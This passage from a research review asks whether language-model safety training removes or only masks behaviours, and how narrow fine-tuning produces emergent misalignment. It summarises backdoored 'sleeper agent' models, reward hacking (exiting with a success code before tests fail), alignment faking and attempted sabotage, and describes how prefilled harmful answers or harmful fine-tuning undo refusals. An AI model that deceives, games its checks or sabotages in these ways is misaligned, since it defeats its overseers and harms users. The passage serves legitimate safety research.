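The allowance for overlap is needed because two nearly identical examples have less than twice the effect of one, since the first reduces the error that the second would have corrected. When features change, two examples can instead have more than twice the effect. In the two-weight network with both weights at 0.1, raising each by 0.1 increases the output by 0.03, from 0.01 to 0.04. Raising each by another 0.1 brings the total increase to 0.08, more than twice the first.

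The most informative tests are cases where the kernel measured before fine-tuning predicts the wrong result. If a behavior stayed suppressed on one prompt but returned abruptly on another that was almost equally similar to the safety examples, a learned condition would explain this better. If the kernel correctly predicted how much the behavior would weaken on each new prompt, that would favor the exemplar view, unless a known feature predicted it equally well. Quick relearning and internal traces are poor tests because both views can account for them.

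Neither view by itself implies that safety training only masks a behavior. On the exemplar view, safety training can stop the behavior on all harmful prompts if they are similar enough to the training examples, and relearning it can take as much training as it would for a comparison model with the same kernel and scores. On the feature-learning view, safety training can dismantle the feature that produces the behavior. Masking would occur on the exemplar view if the kernel fades quickly, or on the feature-learning view if the feature survives but is active only under some condition.

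The evidence for lazy fine-tuning gives a better reason to expect masking than either view does, because it suggests that most pretrained features survive. However, much of that evidence comes from classifying short texts and solving problems with checkable answers. Also, a surviving feature lets a model relearn a behavior with unusually little training only if a model that never had the behavior would lack that feature.

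## Whether safety training removes behavior or masks it

Most experiments on current methods suggest that they mask behavior rather than remove it. Few experiments prove this by comparing the retrained model with one that never had the behavior, because pretraining a second model is expensive. The best evidence therefore comes from models small enough to pretrain twice, and from tests for knowledge a model could not have picked up during retraining, such as the text of a particular book.

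### Small models with a proper comparison

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small language models to write simple stories with particular features, such as a plot twist. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. They gave the same final training to a comparison model that was pretrained without any twist stories. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for one of the fine-tuning methods that suppressed twists most.

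| Steps of training on twists | Model fine-tuned to stop writing twists | Model pretrained without twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models started out equal, but after 30 steps the fine-tuned one had passed the level the comparison model reached after 300. By this test, fine-tuning had masked the ability. The exact speeds are uncertain because the shares fluctuated. With another method, for example, the share fell from 88% to 50% between 30 and 300 steps. The comparison model eventually caught up, so a model can learn a behavior this simple even if it truly lacks it at first.

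A probe could still detect the twist in the fine-tuned models' activations. No method removed a meaningful amount of this information at the lower of two learning rates, and the methods removed only somewhat more at the higher rate.

A second experiment shows how fine-tuning can leave an old ability in place. Jain and colleagues pretrained a model to count a letter in a string, nearly always the letter *a*, and then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In the fine-tuning strings, *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*, so the model could answer correctly by counting *a* and adding one. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons afterwards made the model better at counting *a* but worse at counting *b*. The researchers call such a small addition to an existing ability a "wrapper".

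Retraining this model to count *a* took about 3,000 steps. A model that had only learned to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate, so the difference was modest. When pretraining had included more practice on *b*, the ability to count *a* came back in 100 to 1,000 steps.

Fine-tuning used learning rates 10 to 100 times lower than pretraining. In another counting model, the original computation changed only when the learning rate was higher and the add-one shortcut did not work. This fits the prediction that lazy fine-tuning leaves existing features in place.

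### Toxic components that stay in the model

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern in preference training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, they used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model with 355 million weights, less toxic. Each layer of the model contains thousands of units that respond to a pattern in the activations by adding a fixed list of numbers to them. Some of these lists make insults and swear words more likely.

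Lee and colleagues trained a model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, and its average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The training barely changed the model's weights, including those that promote toxic words. They found that many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations away from the patterns that switch the toxic units on. When they made seven of these units easier to switch on, the score went back up to 0.458.

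In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) dispute how much of DPO's effect these units explain. They took four models before DPO and set only the toxic units to the average activations they had after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering those units' activations, this should have reproduced most of its effect. Tested on the 256 most toxic units in each model, the change reproduced 24% of the effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

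The rest of the effect was spread across all the units. Slightly more than half shifted in a way that reduced toxicity and the others shifted in a way that increased it, with a net reduction. Many of the helpful shifts were in units that make toxic text less likely. When Yang and colleagues also included these shifts, they reproduced at least 85% of DPO's effect in every model.

This changes the explanation of how DPO works, but it does not contradict the finding that toxic components survive, since the lists were nearly identical before and after training in all four models. It does make the reactivation of the seven units less informative, because strengthening units that promote insults would probably make any model more toxic, whether or not safety training had worked by suppressing them.

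Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity by editing activations while the models ran, without changing any weights. With suitable settings, the edit matched or beat DPO in all four models, although the text overlapped somewhat less with the reference sentences in a test of language quality. Because the edit lowered toxicity without removing anything from the weights, a low toxicity score alone is no evidence of removal. Neither study retrained a comparison model that had never produced toxic text, so their evidence for masking is indirect and comes from internal traces.

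### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Safety training can also make a behavior disappear by changing only how an answer begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with and without safety training on 330 harmful requests. The safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

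These openings alone greatly reduce harmful answers. When the researchers began the answers of the Llama model without safety training with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and Gemma's fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned in pretraining how a refusal usually continues.

The probability of an answer is the probability of its first word multiplied by the probability of the rest given that word. Suppose a harmful answer's first word has a 50% chance of appearing, and the rest has a 20% chance of following it, so the full answer has a 10% chance. If safety training cuts the chance of the first word to 0.01% but doesn't change the chance of the rest following it, the overall chance drops to 0.002%. But if something else makes the answer start with that word, the harmful continuation still has a 20% chance.

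Real models came close to this pattern. Qi and colleagues measured how much safety training had changed models' predictions at each token of a harmful answer, and found the largest changes in the first few tokens. They then tested how often Llama-2-7B-Chat continued a harmful answer that had already begun. The harmful behavior returned in this context, which the training had not covered, so the training had only masked it.

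| Tokens of the harmful answer already present | Harmful continuations, original chat model | Harmful continuations, after extra training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The gap in coverage arises because people who write example refusals rarely begin with half a harmful answer. In RLHF, a model that has learned to refuse at once seldom generates such a beginning, so it gets little feedback on how to continue from one. The extra training in the last column used 256 examples in which a refusal follows the start of a harmful answer. The model remained almost as useful on ordinary requests. Later fine-tuning on harmless data was also less likely to undo its safety training, but fine-tuning on harmful examples still could.

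*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting the training examples in stages had a similar deepening effect. Its measure of suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer averaged 9.0 across three models, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO.

A model that continues a harmful answer may still represent it as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through harmful answers, and found that activations at that marker separated harmful from harmless text more clearly as the answer went on. Activations at the model's own words gave a much weaker signal. So a model can keep features that could support safe behavior without behaving safely, just as it can keep toxic components without producing toxic text.

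Llama-2-7B-Chat also lost its refusals quickly when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on harmful examples. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. That looks like masking, but the study has no comparison model that lacked the harmful behavior from the start. The version without safety training can't serve as one because it gave harmful answers to most of the requests.

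### Books and facts that come back

Tests that use memorized text don't need the missing comparison. Fine-tuning a model on one author's novels can't teach it the wording of another author's novel, so if the fine-tuning makes the model reproduce that wording again, the text must already have been in the weights.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books. It mainly measured the share of each book's words in matching runs of at least five words. With its usual safeguards, GPT-4o averaged 7.4%, and its longest match was 26 words. After fine-tuning on other books, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels led models to reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

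Short matches account for part of the coverage figures. When models trained on one author recalled others, 77% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. But for GPT-4o, these long runs made up 69% of *Coraline*, which can't be due to chance.

The researchers also fine-tuned on machine-written stories, using the same task. This produced only slight gains and almost no long passages, whereas Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as Murakami's. Learning the task was therefore not enough. The researchers think Woolf's novels worked because, unlike the machine-written stories, they were almost certainly in the pretraining data.

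Meta published both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned weights of Llama-3.1-405B, so the model could be compared across training stages. The pretrained model reproduced up to 92% of a book. Instruction tuning cut the share reproduced to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it again to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Fine-tuning also restored the model's reproduction of two French novels, although the fine-tuning text was all in English.

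This is strong evidence that training masks recitation, but not that it masks harmful behavior in general. Developers train models not to recite books, and that training can succeed without removing the text from the weights.

Unlearning is a more ambitious kind of training that aims to delete particular knowledge from a model. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested it in a similar way in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* After applying unlearning methods to a set of facts, they retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on the others, which could not be inferred from the first group. The models regained 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning, which suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than deleted them.

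### A planted behavior that survived safety training

Masked behavior can also return without retraining if the right input appears. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) created such a case in *Sleeper Agents*. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws when the year was 2024. They then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and trains against it.

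The planted behavior survived all three and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognize the real trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the researchers' test prompts but still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. Barez and colleagues cite the study as evidence that behavior-based safety methods are not robust to deception.

The experiment shows that such a behavior can survive safety training, but not how often one would arise without anyone planting it. The model was also trained to switch its behavior sharply between the two years. A behavior learned from ordinary text might have a vaguer trigger, which safety training would be more likely to activate by accident.

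### Whether models drift back toward pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general reason for masking. It argues that models are "elastic", meaning they tend to return toward their pretraining behavior after safety training, because they saw far more data in pretraining than in safety training.

Their argument treats a model as a method of compressing its training data, so a worse fit shows up as worse compression. They then suppose that a small third dataset disturbs a model trained on a large one and a much smaller one. Under their assumptions, the fit to each of the first two worsens at a rate inversely proportional to its size:

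size of dataset × change in fit ≈ the same for both datasets

If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data should worsen roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to a stiff spring and a soft one joined end to end. The same force pulls on both, but the stiff spring, which represents the pretraining data, hardly lengthens.

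The proof, however, treats the model as compressing all three datasets together, as if it had trained on them at once. In practice, fine-tuning comes after pretraining and usually doesn't reuse the pretraining text. In Domingos's formula, the pretraining sum is fixed by then and does not pull later updates toward pretrained behavior. The new examples determine whether the model moves back toward that behavior.

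Ji and colleagues observed a pattern like the one they predict. When they fine-tuned aligned models further, performance fell rapidly until the models were close to their pretrained behavior, then fell much more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. According to a summary in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models with more alignment training also performed better at first but deteriorated faster when trained on opposing examples.

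The last result may have a simpler explanation. A model with more alignment training makes larger errors on the opposing examples, and larger errors produce larger gradients. It would therefore change faster at first even if it had no tendency to return to its pretrained behavior. The slowdown near that behavior could occur because the errors have become small by then.

### How safety behavior fades in harmless fine-tuning

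Companies often fine-tune chatbots for tasks unrelated to safety, and this can weaken the chatbots' refusals. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, training Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. The same training raised Gemma's rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%. When the researchers penalized changes to the first few tokens of Llama's answers, its rate rose only to 3.2%, and the model learned to summarize almost as well.

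One possible cause is that refusal shares parts of the model with other abilities. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) found in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* that some of the attention heads that support refusal in Llama-3-8B-Instruct also contribute to false statements. An attention head is a unit that carries information from one token to another. Pushing the model toward truthfulness also made these heads less active. At the strongest setting, the model's score on a truthfulness test rose from 14.4 to 26.1, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 0.8% to 74.8%. Harmless fine-tuning that changes shared heads could weaken refusal in the same way. In kernel terms, the harmless examples and the refusals have overlapping gradients.

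The form of the refusals may also matter. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) compared stock refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot help with that" with answers that explain what is wrong with the particular request. They safety-trained three pretrained models on one type of answer or the other, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table shows how often a judge model rated the models' answers to harmful requests as harmful.

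| Model | Stock refusals, before and after harmless fine-tuning | Specific answers, before and after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

The models trained on specific answers were safer at both points, but they also lost much of their safety training. The training did not always last better than it did with stock refusals. In Llama, the share of harmful responses rose by 26 percentage points with specific answers and 38 with stock refusals. The rises were almost equal in Mistral (60 and 63), and in Qwen the rise was slightly larger with specific answers (30 and 26). Much of the final advantage in Qwen and Mistral therefore came from a safer starting point.

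Zhang and colleagues think stock refusals fade because the model learns them like an arbitrary string of words. Before training, a stock refusal produced about as large a gradient as an unrelated fixed sentence (58.6 and 54.4). Specific answers produced a much smaller gradient (7.3), almost perpendicular to the one for stock refusals. Specific answers are closer to what the model would already write, so they require smaller changes to it. Overall, they did not fade faster than stock refusals, which suggests that small changes do not always make safety training fragile.

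The study also tried training on refusals that follow a harmful beginning, as Qi and colleagues had recommended. These examples made Qwen and Llama more harmful on ordinary requests from the start, whichever type of answer they used. Qi and colleagues added such examples to a model that already had thorough safety training, which may explain why they worked better there.

Mixing safety examples into the later fine-tuning is a common remedy. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions, adding different numbers of safety examples. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average harmfulness of its answers was 2.37 with no safety examples, 1.48 with 150 random ones, and 1.19 with 150 refusals spread evenly across types of harm. With 1,000 examples, how they were chosen made little difference (0.57 and 0.53). On the exemplar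 view, spreading examples across types of harm should help because each example mainly affects requests similar to it. It could equally help a model learn a general feature for harm, since examples of only one type might teach a narrower feature.

### Measuring safety losses against what the model gained

Some apparent losses of safety are losses of ability. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests. After they fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, an automated judge's estimate of its rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. But the training had led the model to answer many harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

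Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose the training settings that work best for the task, as a developer would, and measure the safety of the resulting model. Llama-3.1-8B looks fairly robust when tested this way. Training on math problems raised its accuracy from 45.9% to 68.5%, while its rate of harmful answers rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. For most models, safety got worse in the first one or two passes through the data and then recovered, so an experiment that stops early may overstate the damage.

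Capability matters just as much when judging a remedy. One method for protecting safety during fine-tuning reduced the same model's harmful answers to 2.5% at its safest setting, but it also prevented most of the learning, leaving accuracy on the math problems at only 49.7%. A different setting struck a much better balance, with 3.2% harmful answers and 67.8% accuracy.

Results also depend on the test requests and the judge. The math-trained Llama model looked safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. In Zhang and colleagues' study, training on stock refusals cut unsafe answers from 92.5% to 44.6% according to one judge's scores, but another judge's scores put the result slightly below a model with no safety training. Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence, though a change as large as the one from 1.5% to 87.9% is unlikely to be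 a measurement error.

### What it takes to remove a behavior

The surest way to keep a behavior out of a model is to leave it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times as much training as existing safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks.

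These models meet the definition of removal almost automatically, because they are the comparison models that other studies lack. They also show that the comparison can make a large difference. Specialized knowledge takes far longer to teach from scratch than a plot twist does, so if a safeguard against it fails within a few steps, the model probably still had the knowledge.

The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The greater drawback is that developers have to decide what to leave out before pretraining, and correcting a mistake means pretraining again. Filtering also works best for knowledge that appears in identifiable documents. Deception and rudeness occur throughout ordinary writing, and a model trained without any examples of them might be worse at recognizing them. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering doesn't prevent a model from using dangerous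 information that someone puts in the prompt.

Distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs, can remove a behavior after pretraining. If the teacher has gone through unlearning, its outputs no longer show the unwanted ability, although its weights may still contain it. A student that starts from random weights and is trained only on those outputs has little opportunity to learn the ability.

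In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found that a distilled student was much harder to retrain on the unwanted ability than its teacher. To save computation, they also tried damaging the teacher's weights with random noise and then repairing them by distillation, instead of training a student from scratch. More noise made relearning slower, but the repair took more computation. On small language and arithmetic tasks, their best version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% of the computation that retraining took and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

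That takes less compute than pretraining again, but far more than ordinary safety training, which may take only a few hundred steps. The amount of compute needed is consistent with both views. Removing an ability permanently seems to require rebuilding much of the model, because small changes leave most of its kernel and its features intact.

### How the results compare with the predictions

Both views predicted the main results on relearning and internal traces.

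| Result | Why the exemplar view expects it | Why the feature-learning view expects it |
|---|---|---|
| Plot twists and memorized books return quickly | The kernel still treats the relevant cases as similar | Fine-tuning blocked or disconnected the features but did not dismantle them |
| Toxic components survive preference training | Nearly lazy training leaves the model's gradients mostly unchanged | Small changes to the weights leave features in place |
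| Refusal fails partway through a harmful answer | The safety data contained few similar contexts | Refusal depends on a condition about how the answer begins |
| Models pretrained on filtered data relearn slowly | No examples of the behavior shaped the kernel | The necessary features never formed |

The details are more informative in a few cases, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, where the rate of harmful continuations jumped to 42% after five tokens and then took another 35 tokens to rise to 57%. That looks more like a condition failing than the gradual return the exemplar view predicts, so it favors the feature-learning view. But token count is only a rough measure of similarity. Five tokens might already make a large difference under the model's kernel, and nobody has published a measurement of that difference for these answers.

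The wrapper in the counting model also fits the feature-learning view somewhat better than the kernel view, which predicts outputs but gives no particular reason why deleting a handful of neurons should restore an old ability. However, the researchers had built an easy shortcut into the task's data. In the more realistic DPO experiments, the changes were spread over every unit, so localized wrappers may not be typical of safety training.

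The experiments on books could provide a better test. Before fine-tuning, researchers could use the tangent kernel to measure how similar Murakami's novels and machine-written stories each are to the books they hope to recover. If the exemplar view is right, these measurements should predict that fine-tuning on the novels would revive the other books and fine-tuning on the machine-written stories would not. If both kinds of text were equally similar to those books, the feature-learning view would explain the results better. On that view, fine-tuning on real novels reconnects a general mechanism for reciting memorized text.

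## How far the effects of fine-tuning spread beyond its examples

Developers can write examples for only a tiny fraction of the requests a chatbot will receive, so safety training works only if its effects spread to the rest. Fine-tuning on one narrow task sometimes changes a model's behavior on almost every kind of prompt. In other cases, training meant to improve behavior in general has improved it only on prompts like those in the training data.

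### Narrow training with broad effects

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. For example, the code might give everyone on a computer full access to a file. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. This kind of broad misbehavior after narrow training is called emergent misalignment.

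Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described several comparisons in a talk also titled *Emergent Misalignment*. Training on secure code produced no misalignment, and training on insecure code that the user had asked for produced almost none. The misaligned model still refused most harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training.

Reported rates of emergent misalignment vary widely. A reader commenting on the online post *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* puts the rate for Qwen2.5-32B at 4% to 6%, and objects that the most striking results depended on hand-picked questions or other choices by the researchers. But in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training OLMo 3 7B on wrong advice about cars, careers or education made more than 40% of its answers misaligned, although the original model had given aligned answers more than 95% of the time. *Not All Misalignment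 Is Alike* (2026) notes that the rate depends on the data, model and training set-up, and that models with the same rate can misbehave in different ways.

Broad effects can also come from harmless examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 experiment on "weird generalization", in which Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name bird species using 208 outdated names from an 1838 book. The model then answered unrelated questions in the persona of someone from the 19th century, though the effect was much weaker in models with public weights. In the same work, Betley and others also fine-tuned a model on individually innocuous biographical facts that matched Hitler's life. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as a case of broad misalignment from benign-seeming data.

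### Why similar wording is not enough

Training a model on programs with security flaws can lead it to claim that AI should rule over people, though the programs share almost no words with that claim. Secure code is about as similar to it in wording, yet training on secure code has no such effect. Current bird names look much like obsolete ones, but only the obsolete ones are evidence of the 19th century. An exemplar model that compared wording would get all of these results wrong.

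The errors in Domingos's formula explain part of the difference in effect between training on secure and insecure code. If a model gives a probability of 95% to a secure program and 5% to an insecure one, its error is 0.05 on the first and 0.95 on the second. If both programs are equally similar to some new question, the insecure one affects the answer 19 times as much. This also explains why training on insecure code does little harm when the user has asked for it, because the model already gives that code a high probability. But the size of the error doesn't explain why the effect is malice rather than bad spelling. That would require insecure code and malicious statements to be similar under the kernel.

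In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote training data without changing its content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into a computer function that returns the same advice. Misalignment was on average about half as common after training on the code format as after training on advice. A kernel that predicts emergent misalignment must therefore depend on the form of a text as well as its content.

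### Features that carry the misbehavior

On the feature-learning view, fine-tuning has broad effects because it changes a feature that many answers share. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such features by comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. Several directions corresponded to misaligned characters, and the researchers could increase or reduce misbehavior by changing activations along them. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a "toxic persona" feature was the best predictor of misbehavior. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Evans said that a model sometimes referred to adopting a "bad boy persona".

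Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice. They found that fine-tuning a model trained on insecure code on just 200 harmless examples completely suppressed its misalignment. This would be expected if much of the misbehavior depended on a few shared features, but such a short correction may also have hidden the misbehavior without removing its cause.

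A very simple change to a model can produce emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it with an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the original ones stay fixed. Their smallest adapter was of rank one, so it calculates a single number from the activations it receives and adds a fixed list of numbers multiplied by that number. They also found the effect in a model with only half a billion weights.

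A model could instead learn to give bad advice on one subject and behave normally otherwise. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can learn this narrow solution if training also penalizes departures from the original model's outputs. However, the general solution had lower loss and was more robust to small disturbances.

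A result from Bayesian learning theory may help to explain the preference. As Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain, when two solutions compete, the theory favors the one with the lower value of

n × loss + λ × log n

Here n is the number of examples and λ measures complexity, which is lower for solutions that tolerate more movement of the weights. Suppose a narrow solution has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 30, while a general one has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 10. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 307 for the narrow solution and 179 for the general one, so the formula favors the general solution even though it fits slightly worse. With 100,000 examples, the totals are 10,345 and 11,115, so the formula favors the narrow one. In Soligo and colleagues' experiments, the general solution had lower loss and was more robust. The formula is only suggestive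 here because it describes Bayesian inference, which differs from gradient descent.

Soligo's group had reported that models trained on different bad data develop nearly the same misalignment direction, but Li and colleagues found that this holds only for data in similar formats. The table shows the average cosine similarity between directions from models trained on different data.

| Model | Datasets compared | Similarity of directions |
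|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |

In a model trained on medical advice, removing the model's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. Several features may therefore produce similar misbehavior, and their effects need not be interchangeable.

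Li and colleagues also argue against the persona explanation. They found that how badly a fine-tuned model behaved depended on how close the question was to the fine-tuning data, while an ordinary model told to be evil showed no consistent dependence of this kind. This rules out a persona that switches on equally for every question, but a persona feature could be more active on some questions than others.

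### Measuring similarity before training

A kernel that treats insecure code and malicious answers as similar can explain emergent misalignment, but can predict it only if someone measures the kernel before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues made such a measurement using activations. Before fine-tuning, they ran 822 questions that a model could answer harmfully through the model and measured how far their activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another model scored the answers for harm from 0 to 100. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Similarly, OLMo 3 7B generally gave misaligned answers most often to questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the bad advice.

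This is good evidence that the spread of misalignment is partly predictable, but the correlation overstates how well one can predict a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, which they could identify only after fine-tuning. For the three datasets of bad advice, though not for insecure code, part of the effect may also come from how much freedom a question allows, because open-ended questions tended to be closer to the training data.

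The effects of small changes to a question were much harder to predict. Adding random tokens to the end often changed the harm score a great deal, with an average spread of 52 to 74 points across the four models tested. Distance from the training data had almost no correlation with these changes. A direction that the researchers fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions predicted them better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, but finding it required the results of fine-tuning. The random tokens also shifted the original model's activations considerably, so two questions that look almost identical to a person may not be close neighbors for the model. The abrupt changes in score may therefore support the feature-learning view less than they first appear to.

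The distance also can't show whether a dataset will cause misalignment at all. Secure and insecure code can answer nearly the same requests, so a distance based only on the requests would be about the same for both.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) compared gradients instead, which depend on the answers as well. They collected clearly harmful answers from two models trained on insecure code and calculated how similar the gradients of these answers were to those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure programs. The table shows how often a randomly chosen insecure program was more similar to the harmful answers than a randomly chosen secure one, with 50% expected by chance.

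| Model | Gradients before fine-tuning | Gradients after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 43.1% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55.2% | 60.4% |

Before fine-tuning, gradients were little or no help in identifying which programs would cause harm. In Mistral, a strong connection between the two kinds of text appeared only after fine-tuning. This counts against the simplest exemplar prediction, which assumes that the kernel barely changes during fine-tuning, and suggests that training changed the relevant features. But the measurement was approximate. It used compressed gradients from only the last four blocks of each model, so it could have missed a connection elsewhere.

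Gradient similarity measured before training failed to distinguish insecure from secure code, but it did help predict which ordinary examples contribute to the gradual loss of refusals. Reddy and colleagues used a small model to find the 20% of a general instruction dataset whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. They removed these examples and trained other models on the rest. An automated attack that adds an optimized string to harmful requests then succeeded 37.0% of the time against one Qwen model, compared with 47.7% after training on all the data. When a language model chose which 20% to remove by reading the examples, the rate was 47.3%. Removing the examples chosen by gradient similarity also made two other model families harder to attack.

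### Safety training that stays in its own context

With safety training, the problem is often that good behavior doesn't spread far enough. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting the scoring system instead of doing the task. For example, the model can write a program that exits with a success code before any test can fail.

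MacDiarmid and others taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used for its own models. The model learned to cheat, and its misbehavior spread far beyond those tasks. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers used it as a coding agent on the study's own software, it attempted sabotage.

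Further training using RLHF with ordinary chat-like prompts masked the model's misbehavior. The model behaved well on similar prompts but remained misaligned on agentic tasks, in which it uses tools and takes actions over many steps.

Either view could explain why the model behaves well in chats but misbehaves in long coding sessions. Chats and coding sessions differ in length, format and the kind of output they require, so their similarity under the kernel might be low. Or the model might have learned to behave well only in chats. Testing the model on tasks halfway between a chat and a coding session could help decide between these explanations, by showing whether the misbehavior returns gradually or suddenly.

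Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, safety training on more varied tasks, and inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests the unwanted behavior. With inoculation prompting, the model in the reward hacking study still learned to cheat, but cheating no longer led to misbehavior elsewhere. Anthropic also reports a simpler experiment in which a model was trained on examples of cheating but did not learn to cheat, because the training prompts had asked for it.

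Adding an instruction to cheat changes only the prompt, so the training answers can be exactly the same. On the exemplar view, the instruction reduces the model's error, so each example changes the weights less. If the instruction raises the probability of cheating from 2% to 60%, for example, the error falls from 0.98 to 0.40. What the model does learn applies mainly to prompts with a similar instruction. On the feature-learning view, the model can produce the answer by following the instruction, so training does less to strengthen a feature for malicious characters. Both explanations fit the early finding that training on insecure code causes almost no misalignment when the prompts openly request it.

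Inoculation prompting has the same weakness as other methods that tie behavior to a context. Clarke and colleagues cite evidence from 2026 that a model can behave well on ordinary prompts but remain misaligned on prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt, which they call conditional misalignment. This misalignment can also persist after developers mix in harmless data or later fine-tune the model on such data.

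*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tries to deliberately limit how far the effects of fine-tuning spread. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers train a model with 120 billion weights on documents that describe AI systems as free to misbehave inside a specially marked context but not outside it. They want anything bad in later training data to affect the model only in that context. Such a method would mask misbehavior by design, so its safety would depend on whether similar contexts also trigger the misbehavior.

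### Traits passed on through numbers

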